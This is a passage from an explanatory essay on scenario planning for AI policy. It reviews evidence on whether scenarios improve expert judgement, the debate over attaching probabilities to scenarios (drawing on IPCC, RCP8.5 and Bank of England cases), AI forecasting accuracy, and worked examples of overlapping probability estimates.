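Tversky and Koehler also found that when people judge only an event and its opposite, the two probabilities add up to 100%. When people judge more than two mutually exclusive possibilities one by one, the total tends to exceed 100%. The excess is smaller when they estimate frequencies, which is another reason to ask in how many of 100 futures each possibility would occur.

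### Which experts scenarios misled

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes generally forecast better, but a scenario exercise eliminated their advantage.

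Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes how, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. When he asked the simple question, their probabilities added up to 1. When he divided the future into many branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility, the experts' probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09.

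Scaling the figures down until they add up to 100% doesn't restore the original forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays together and 30% that it breaks up. After imagining many kinds of break-up, she still gives 70% to Canada staying together, but the chances she gives the break-ups now add up to 88%. Scaling the 158% total down to 100% leaves 44% for staying together and 56% for a break-up, so a break-up is now the more likely outcome in her forecast. Collins reports that after such adjustments the foxes were only as accurate as the hedgehogs.

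Econlib (2006) reports that Tetlock ran a similar exercise on Japan's economy, and that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most easily misled. They probably knew enough to make every branch sound plausible. Hedgehogs were more inclined to dismiss the unfamiliar branches, which protected their accuracy this time but also meant the exercise had not opened their minds.

Econlib also notes that the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence against the exercise than it sounds, because once Canada stayed together, anything that had made experts take a break-up more seriously was bound to lower their scores. If Quebec had left, the same experts might have scored well. The totals are stronger evidence, because mutually exclusive outcomes can't have a combined probability of 158%, whatever happens.

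Planners who use overlapping trajectories lose this warning sign, because a total of 1.6 could come from real overlap or from estimates inflated by imagining disasters. To tell the difference, they would have to estimate the probability of each mutually exclusive combination of trajectories and check whether those probabilities add up to 1.

### Do scenarios make people less confident?

Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. Schoemaker tested this on MBA students in experiments published in 1993. The students made forecasts about business questions they had chosen, such as profit margins, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. He suggested that scenario planning works by using one bias against another. A vivid story makes an unlikely future feel more plausible than it should, which may help someone who had barely considered it. Tetlock's findings on the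 forecasters he called foxes suggest that people who are already open-minded can end up giving unlikely futures too much weight.

A later experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite effect. Psychology undergraduates forecast matters such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who read scenarios became more confident than a control group. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) points out that Schoemaker had no control group and that his students knew more about their topics. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

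Phadnis and colleagues then studied people making real plans. They ran one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted advice on investments such as roads, railway lines and ports over the next 30 years. The agencies invited executives, public officials and other experts with knowledge of the region. The workshops worked like this:

1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were.
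2. The researchers assigned experts at random to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of backgrounds in each group.
3. Each group discussed its scenario. Every expert divided 100 points among the investments according to their usefulness in that scenario, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful.
4. After answering the original questions again, the experts heard the other groups' results and discussed which investments would be useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none.
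5. They then answered the questions a third time.

At a state transport department, the researchers compared experts' judgements before and after the workshop. The experts changed their recommendation, their confidence or both in 55% of 343 cases. But they were highly certain in 158 cases before and 157 after, and the overall spread of confidence did not change significantly. At an ocean port, 69% of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814. Some experts evidently became more confident and others less.

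The scenarios affected the experts' choices more consistently. After working with a single scenario, experts became more favourable to investments that were useful in it and less favourable to those that weren't. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so this probably didn't happen because like-minded experts ended up in the same group. After seeing several scenarios, experts also preferred more flexible ways of making particular investments.

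This is encouraging for planners who want to keep their options open, but there was no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some of the changes may therefore have come from a day of discussion with well-informed colleagues. It is also too early to know whether the experts' new preferences were better, since the investments are meant to serve the region for 30 years. Flexibility also costs money, and a group that always preferred it might pay for options it never used.

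The effect of a single scenario is the most important result for overlapping trajectories. If a council gives one team a scenario about job cuts and another a scenario about a market correction, each team will probably propose measures suited to its own scenario. The council then has to give both teams the combined scenario and ask again.

### Popularity and proof

According to Phadnis and colleagues, 38% of America's 1,000 largest companies reported using scenario planning by 1981. That shows that managers thought it worth trying, but not that it improved their results. Phadnis and colleagues also cite a field study that associated scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but they note that successful companies may be more likely to use it.

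Much of the other support consists of stories about individual companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario convinced one company's managers to invest in retail locations. The article also says that evidence about the effect on executives' judgement is almost nonexistent. Much of what people know about Shell, the most famous case, comes from Wack, who was describing his own work and still thought it had limited influence.

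Later reviews make similar criticisms. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence. Derbyshire and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, argued that the pandemic had made the need for evidence even more urgent. In October 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues called the evidence mixed on whether scenario planning counters tunnel vision and similar biases.

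The gap exists partly because scenario planning is hard to study. Organisations do it in different ways and often keep their strategies secret. A good decision can turn out badly through bad luck, so researchers can't judge the method by a few outcomes. In one experiment that Phadnis and colleagues cite, students who had used scenarios rated their own decisions more highly. They were also less influenced by how the researchers worded the problem, which is better evidence than their own ratings.

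Forecasting tournaments offer a more objective test, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes one in which organisers gave forecasters less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. He considers it a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgement. However, a tournament measures only prediction. A hospital that keeps paper records in case of a cyber attack may have made a good decision even if it overestimated the chance of an attack.

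A set of scenarios can also be tested by checking whether it includes what later happens. Abdelwahed and colleagues' software produced three outcomes for the Suez Canal, starting from conditions on 1 January 2021. These covered the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. A manufacturer using the set would have known that ships might be delayed but not that production might stop, the risk it most needed to plan for.

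None of these experiments used scenarios about AI. The results on how people judge stories probably carry over, since they held for subjects as different as floods and heart attacks. The workshop results are less certain to carry over, because a port finds out over decades whether an investment was useful, while a council planning to late 2028 may find out within months and can change its mind.

### Three ways to misuse a set

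A scenario isn't likely just because it falls between a slower one and a faster one, though planners can be tempted to choose it as a safe forecast. Suppose a council thinks local employers will dismiss either nobody or 500 clerks. If it plans for 250, it will either pay for retraining places that nobody needs or leave half the clerks without one. Planning for 250 might still be a sensible compromise, but the council has to compare the costs to know. Overlapping trajectories often have no middle. For example, a pension saver can't infer from moderate progress in AI whether investment will fall.

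Readers can also mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast, and good writing makes this more likely. Writers add names, dates and motives to help readers imagine a future, but each detail makes the exact story less likely. A hospital manager who prepares for hackers to strip the safeguards from a particular kind of model in December 2027 may neglect to prepare for an ordinary failure at the hospital's software supplier. Ending each scenario with a short statement of its condition and the consequences that matter, without the plot, would help.

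People can also use scenarios to justify a policy they have already chosen. The transport experts became more favourable to whatever did well in the scenario they had worked with, so an official could get a preferred result by choosing the scenario. For example, a ministry that wanted to subsidise data centres might discuss only futures with fast AI progress and strong demand. That selection would be misleading even if every statement in the scenarios were reasonable.

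Planners may also leave out scenarios for innocent reasons. The Department of Health and Social Care left out the two British scenarios with a market fall because it wanted to concentrate on highly capable AI. To guard against such omissions, innocent or not, someone other than the policy's sponsor should choose the scenarios and include at least one in which the policy would fail.

### Has a government changed a decision?

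Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword to the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios that people across government have used the earlier set to stress-test policies and explore AI's effects. The office adds that the scenarios are in regular demand. This is good evidence that civil servants find them useful enough to ask for. But McLean doesn't name a policy that changed as a result, and a department can test a plan against five scenarios without changing it.

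The health department's exercise is better documented, and it raised some difficult questions. That is an achievement if nobody had asked them before, but it falls short of changing a decision.

Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes how the office would like departments to use the new set, and gives no example of a changed decision either. Teams are to ask whether their plan still works in each scenario, where it fails, what they would need to monitor and whether their own proposal makes some scenarios more likely. The office also recommends "backcasting", in which a team picks a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Backcasting can show that a goal needs preparations nobody has started, but a team can also easily use it to justify a favourite policy by choosing a future that depends on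 that policy.

A department could produce stronger evidence quite cheaply. Before the exercise, officials would write down what they intend to do, how much they would spend and what would change their minds. Afterwards they would record any changes and the reasons for them. Some plans would have changed anyway, so the government could give half its policy teams a scenario workshop now and the other half six months later. If the early group revised many more of its plans during those six months, the workshops would be the likely cause. Judging whether the revised plans were better would take longer, and outside reviewers who didn't know which teams had attended could help.

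## Should the scenarios carry probabilities?

If a department's plan fails in one of five scenarios, whether to change the plan depends partly on how likely that scenario is. Authors disagree about whether to publish such probabilities. The Government Office for Science gives none for its five scenarios, while the appliedAI Institute gives its three scenarios probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45%. Climate scientists had the same argument 25 years ago, and central banks have had a similar one more recently.

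### Can a planner do without weights?

The case for probabilities starts from limited resources. A council can't prepare for everything, and choosing what to prepare for gives some futures more weight than others. People can check those weights only if the council states them.

Planners with limited money have to choose between scenarios only when those scenarios call for different preparations. Paper records would help a hospital through a cyber attack, a supplier's bankruptcy or a sudden suspension of AI agents, so its manager can pay for them without ranking the three dangers. But few measures are that versatile. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, recommends scenario planning because forecasts of AI are so unreliable, but it expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others. The planner then has to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

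Choosing what to do implies a judgement of probability, though not an exact one. A council that signs the £50,000 retraining agreement is acting as if the chance of needing it is above 2.5%, but it might believe the chance is 3% or 90%. An outsider can't read probabilities straight from a budget either, because a hospital may sensibly spend nothing on a likely problem that is cheap to fix afterwards. Writing a scenario also involves judging likelihood. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, points out that authors must think even an extreme scenario likely enough to justify the time spent on it.

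Stating a probability makes it only partly checkable. If a minister gives a market correction a 30% chance and one happens, that doesn't prove her wrong. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether the things she rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. But her colleagues can question the number before anyone acts on it, and they may discover that by "correction" she meant a 10% fall in investment while they meant a collapse.

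Readers who get no probabilities also tend to make up their own. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many users of one set of climate scenarios estimated probabilities by counting the scenarios, or treated every value in the range as equally likely. A fall in the AI market happens in two of the five British AI scenarios, so counting would give it a 40% chance. It happens in none of the three that the Department of Health and Social Care kept, so counting only those would give 0%, even though the department's selection doesn't change how likely a fall is.

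### Where would the numbers come from?

Opponents reply that the numbers would be invented. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) argued that experts' probabilities may describe the world poorly under deep uncertainty, and that decision-makers will believe whichever probabilities suit their values and priorities. For example, a ministry that wants to subsidise data centres could easily find an expert who expects fast AI progress.

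*Global-Change Scenarios* accepts part of this objection. Forecasters routinely give probabilities for some social and economic matters, such as population and economic growth, but do so badly or not at all for technological innovation, which AI planners most want to know about. Experts can widen their ranges to reflect how little they know, but a very wide range may be useless.

Whether a wide probability range is useful depends on the decision. Suppose experts can say only that AI agents have a 10% to 60% chance of taking over routine customer service by late 2028. That is enough for the council to sign its retraining agreement at £50,000 and refuse it at £1 million. The council would need a better estimate only at a price in between, such as £480,000, where signing is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30%.

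Lempert and colleagues distinguish two uses of probability. One is to make a claim about the world, for example that very strong warming is less likely than moderate warming. The other is to summarise a comparison, for example that policy A beats policy B for anyone who thinks strong warming more likely than weak. The one-in-six threshold for the retraining reserve summarises a comparison, and calculating it required no forecast. Readers may mistake such numbers for claims about the world, an error Lempert and colleagues call the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", a phrase borrowed from Alfred North Whitehead.

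Practitioners of robust decision making prefer to leave probabilities until late in the analysis. In one climate study, the case for abandoning a robust strategy for cutting emissions depended almost entirely on the probabilities of drastic climate damage and a highly variable climate, so policymakers could debate two numbers instead of dozens.

This doesn't remove subjective judgement, and Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that in many respects it adds more. Analysts still decide which models, ranges and strategies to include, and a strategy may look robust only because they left out a future in which it would fail.

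It is also hard to say what a probability for a detailed story would cover. An exact sequence of events has almost no chance of happening. A probability for the British Open Frontier scenario would make sense only if it covered every future that resembles Open Frontier more than it resembles the other four scenarios, and two readers could draw that boundary in different places. *Global-Change Scenarios* suggests using looser terms in these cases, such as "more likely" or "roughly equal". The problem is smaller for a single trajectory with a narrow condition, such as a fall of at least a third in data-centre spending within a year. Two people can agree on what a 30% chance of that would cover.

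### Do probabilities draw attention to the wrong scenario?

A reader who sees one scenario at 50% and another at 5% may prepare only for the likelier one, which can be a bad mistake. Suppose a hospital faces a 70% chance of short AI outages costing £200,000 in total, and a 10% chance that its supplier goes bankrupt, costing £5 million. The average loss is £140,000 from the outages and £500,000 from the bankruptcy, so the less likely event deserves more attention. *Global-Change Scenarios* notes that health, safety and national security officials routinely study severe dangers that they consider much less than 1% likely.

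Readers don't spread their attention evenly across scenarios even when the probabilities are missing. Some authors always write an even number of scenarios so that readers can't settle on the middle one. Readers may also assume that authors included a dramatic scenario because they thought it likely, and printing "about 1%" beside it would correct that impression. The better remedy for misplaced attention is to print each scenario's likely damage next to its probability.

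### What if policy changes the odds?

Publishing a probability can also change the outcome. If a government hears that mass redundancies have a 40% chance and pays to prevent them, they may never happen, and the forecast will look wrong because the government acted on it.

*Global-Change Scenarios* argues that this objection is weaker than it sounds. A published probability changes the outcome only if it strongly influences its readers and those readers strongly influence events. A scenario without a probability could have the same effect. In AI, however, a few companies build the leading models, so a warning that persuaded two of them to slow down might change the odds for everyone.

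People also need different probabilities depending on what they control. A call-centre worker needs to know the chance of redundancies after allowing for whatever the government may do. Similarly, a port manager planning for higher seas might reasonably ignore the very highest emissions paths, because decades of worsening damage would probably push governments to act.

A finance minister can't use the worker's figure. Suppose forecasters assume she will pay for retraining, so they tell her that mass redundancies are unlikely, and she then cancels the retraining as unnecessary. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes the same contradiction in climate policy, where scenarios that assume strict emissions cuts could seem to show that the cuts are unnecessary. The minister needs two probabilities of mass redundancies, one with the retraining and one without. For similar reasons, Sarma and colleagues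 want forecasters to ask how the odds would change under different policies, although they advise planners not to spend time debating precise probabilities.

### Forty climate scenarios without odds

Climate scientists have had the fullest version of this dispute. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Researchers produced them with six computer models and varied assumptions about population, technology and economic growth. The report assigned no probabilities and stated that no single scenario was most likely.

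Critics wanted the scenarios to carry probabilities. Emissions in 2100 were about 5 billion tonnes of carbon in one prominent scenario and 30 billion in another, and a government deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions would want to know how likely each extreme was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made this argument in *Nature* in 2001. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises his side as arguing that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers inevitably will, without the techniques experts have for controlling well-known biases.

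Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, defended the opposite view in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. According to the IPCC, people on this side of the debate distrust expert probabilities because of deep uncertainty.

As Schneider predicted, many users assumed their own probabilities. The developers' defence didn't help, because they called six prominent scenarios "equally sound" and denied that this meant equally likely, but gave no guidance on what else it might mean. By the time the dispute became prominent, the writing team had broken up, so it could hardly have added probabilities even if it had wanted to.

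That doesn't show that probabilities for all 40 scenarios would have been any good. *Global-Change Scenarios* concludes only that probabilities are most useful when a scenario set mainly projects one or a few numbers, and least useful for rich stories. They also matter more when a set has many different users who can't question its authors. The emissions scenarios began as stories, but most people used only the figures. Their developers may therefore have had a responsibility to say how likely various emissions levels were, even if they couldn't do so for the stories.

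The British AI scenarios are in a similar position, because people across government use them and most will never meet the team that wrote them. The Government Office for Science could reasonably give rough odds for its three levels of AI capability in 2030 without giving any for its five scenarios.

Probabilities may not suit every user. *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (Dessai and Hulme, 2004) concluded that the question was still unsettled, and that the answer depended on the purpose of the analysis, its timescale and even the analyst's training.

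### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers later had trouble with one scenario, RCP8.5, in which emissions rise very high and the world burns far more coal. Its developers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy and attached no likelihood to it. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) describes how people nevertheless came to call it "business as usual", which suggests that it is the likely result without a concerted effort to cut emissions.

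Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. They also labelled the main scenarios by likelihood, as the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) reports. Critics replied that a single set of best estimates could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty, and that changing course would be costly if the world developed differently.

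By 2026, the researchers preparing new scenarios had judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 to be implausible. According to Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*, they cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. Others replied that the scenario had never been very plausible, so dropping it was no evidence of progress. Both explanations can be true, since a scenario can start out unlikely and become even less likely.

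A clear label would probably have prevented much of the confusion, but choosing one is hard. Authors often reuse one another's scenarios or write extreme ones on purpose, so published scenarios are not a sample of possible futures, and the 90th percentile among them does not correspond to a 10% chance. A label can also go out of date. RCP8.5 might look more plausible today if renewable energy had stayed expensive and governments had done nothing.

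The same could happen to the British Take-Off scenario, because a newspaper could easily present it as where AI is heading. A dated note of one or two sentences could reduce that risk by explaining that the scenario sits at the top of the range and describing what would have to happen first.

### Fan charts at the Bank of England

Climate scenarios run to 2100, but central banks forecast over periods much closer to the two-year window. The Bank of England looks up to three years ahead. Since the 1990s, it has published fan charts, which show a band around the central inflation forecast. The band widens further into the future and is paler for less likely outcomes. The whole fan is meant to contain inflation nine times out of ten.

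In November 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In 2024 he recommended that it drop its fan charts, which show probability ranges around a forecast, and publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast. He said the charts had weak foundations, added little useful information and attracted little public attention.

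The Bank has since published such scenarios. In May 2025, for example, it described one in which weak demand pulled inflation down and another in which persistent rises in pay and prices kept it up.

Bernanke's advice suggests that an event's probability is of limited use unless we also know the cause. A fan chart can show a 10% chance that inflation will exceed some level, but the right interest rate may depend on whether the cause is an energy shock or a rapid rise in wages. A hospital has the same problem if it learns only that it has a 20% chance of losing its AI software. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the hospital can look for another, but if regulators suspend all such software, it needs staff who can do the work by hand.

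His review is weaker support for leaving out likelihoods altogether. Readers can still learn roughly what the Bank expects from the central forecast, and they can use the scenarios to see how events might depart from it. The British AI scenarios have no central forecast, so they give readers less guidance than the Bank's reports do. But the Bank can test its forecasts against decades of inflation figures, and nobody has a comparable record for AI.

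### How good are short-range AI forecasts?

Some of the evidence comes from Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of thousands of events. Convergence Analysis cites two reviews of the site's record on AI. One found that forecasts in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. The other, by Mühlbacher and Scoblic, looked at other AI questions and was more favourable, though they agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most.

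The yes-or-no forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. To calculate this score, count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the forecast probability, square the result, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who always said 71% and was right 71% of the time would score about 0.206. The Metaculus forecasts were therefore somewhat better than guessing. Such forecasts might help a council decide whether a risk is above 3%, but probably not whether it is 15% or 20%.

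More recent evidence is mixed. Benchmark results suggest that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel has substantially underestimated progress, but the median dates on Metaculus for general AI have at times moved later. The benchmark results are also a weak reason to move every AI forecast earlier, because benchmark scores and the arrival of general AI are different things, and an error in forecasting one is a poor guide to correcting forecasts of the other.

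Discussion doesn't necessarily produce agreement. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, subject experts debated for months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The participants exchanged thousands of forecasts and had incentives to persuade one another, but the two groups' estimates of extinction risk from AI did not converge. That question concerned the distant future, and people may agree more readily about the next two years. Still, a planner should be wary of averaging the estimates of two groups that disagree this much. If the experts say 20% and the superforecasters say 2%, the average, 11%, represents neither group's view.

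Sarma and colleagues report that wording a question differently can shift experts' estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of advanced AI stays the same. They also warn that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell yet how well calibrated most forecasters are.

Opponents of probabilities can reasonably cite this record as a reason to distrust the numbers. Supporters can reply that we know about these errors only because the forecasters wrote their numbers down. Scenarios without probabilities may have been just as wrong, but nobody can tell.

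### Using forecasts to tell which scenario is under way

In a 2020 Foreign Affairs article, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasts. Planners write several scenarios without trying to say which will happen. For each one, they identify early signs that it is coming true and turn these into a cluster of precise questions that forecasters can answer within months or a few years. If the forecasts in one cluster start to rise, planners take that scenario more seriously.

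For the job-cuts trajectory, a council might ask whether any British employer with more than 10,000 office staff will announce by the end of 2027 that it is dismissing at least a tenth of them because of AI agents. Forecasters can estimate the chance of this more easily than the chance of a whole scenario, and everyone will know the answer in 2028. The forecast may also give the council some warning, for example by rising from 10% to 40% months before any employer makes an announcement. The AI Pathways questions on Metaculus take a similar approach to AI scenarios.

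The hard part is choosing the questions. A question is useful only if its answer would change what people expect. Suppose the council puts the chance of widespread job cuts at 40% and considers two questions, with invented figures:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Chance of job cuts after "yes" | Chance of job cuts after "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a large employer announce such dismissals? | 30% | 75% | 25% | 21 points |
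| Will a new model set a record on a coding benchmark? | 50% | 42% | 38% | 2 points |

For the employer question, a "yes" would raise the estimate by 35 points and a "no" would lower it by 15. Weighting the sizes of these changes by 30% and 70% gives an average of 21 points. The council would learn very little from the coding benchmark, though it may get more headlines.

The Forecasting Research Institute developed this idea into "conditional trees". Experts name events that would significantly change their view of some distant outcome, then estimate how likely each event is and how likely the outcome is with and without it. The events form branches, which can split on further events. For a study published in 2024, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then judged how much knowing the answers would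 help them predict whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions answerable by 2030, the average question from the trees was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

The result shows that popular questions can be a poor choice for planners. But the study measured how much a few forecasters expected the answers to change their estimates, and the new estimates might not be more accurate. The questions also concerned an outcome far outside a two-year window. A council would have to build its own tree, which should at least be easier to check, because the council will know by late 2028 whether the job cuts happened.

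### Probabilities within a scenario

Authors who don't want to estimate the chance of a scenario can still estimate what would happen inside it. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) gives probabilities for emissions, assuming that a particular IPCC storyline holds. Dessai and Hulme had also seen promise in combining conditional probabilities with scenarios.

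An adviser on hospital software could do the same. She may have no idea whether AI investment will fall, but she may know suppliers' finances well enough to estimate that a hospital's supplier has a 30% chance of failing if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each hospital can then add its own view of the market:

P(supplier fails) = 0.30 × P(correction) + 0.05 × P(no correction)

A manager who gives a market correction a 10% chance calculates a 7.5% chance of failure, and one who gives it a 50% chance calculates 17.5%. They can use the same advice despite disagreeing about the correction, and can see how much the disagreement matters. If a backup contract is worth buying whenever the chance of failure is above 5%, they should both buy it.

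This division of labour works best when the adviser knows more about the consequences than about the condition. It is less helpful for a condition such as a government suspension of AI agents, where the consequences depend on details of rules that nobody has written yet.

### Overlapping scenarios and the 100% rule

The probabilities of overlapping trajectories need not add up to 100%, unlike those of the appliedAI Institute's three courses. Suppose ministers in the retraining example give displacement a 40% chance, a correction 30% and neither 50%. The total is 120% because these figures imply a 20% chance that displacement and a correction happen together. An official who thinks the total is a mistake might scale the figures down to 33%, 25% and 42%, which would lower three reasonable estimates for no reason and remove the chance of both happening. The tax-paid fund would then look £1 billion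 better than the reserve, although the reserve is the better choice under the original figures.

Ministers should therefore estimate the chance of each trajectory separately, then the chance of any combination that could make a plan fail. For the retraining fund, the only combination that matters is displacement together with a market correction. If displacement has a 40% chance, the chance of both exceeds one in six when a correction would be more than about 42% likely once displacement had happened. Ministers can discuss that likelihood directly, for example by asking whether investors would lose confidence as angry voters demanded restrictions, or buy more AI shares as companies cut their wage bills.

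Asking the question the other way round can also reveal inconsistent estimates. Suppose the ministers think a correction has a 50% chance if displacement happens, which makes the chance of both 20%. Then they give a correction a 30% chance overall and say employers would respond to it with mass redundancies half the time, which makes the chance of both 15%. At least one of their answers must be wrong, and it is better to find this out before choosing a fund.

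If further discussion doesn't settle the matter, they can publish a range:

| What happens by late 2028 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Displacement, with or without a correction | 40% |
| A correction, with or without displacement | 30% |
| Both | 15–20% |
| Neither | 45–50% |

These rows overlap, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. If the chance of both displacement and a correction is 15%, the probabilities that must add up to 100% are 25% for displacement alone, 15% for a correction alone, 15% for both and 45% for neither.

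The range includes the one-in-six threshold, so the ministers still can't be sure which fund is better on average. But the choice matters less than they feared. At 15%, the reserve costs £0.1 billion more on average than the tax-paid fund, and at 20% it costs £0.2 billion less. With averages this close, they could reasonably choose the reserve because its worst result is much less bad.
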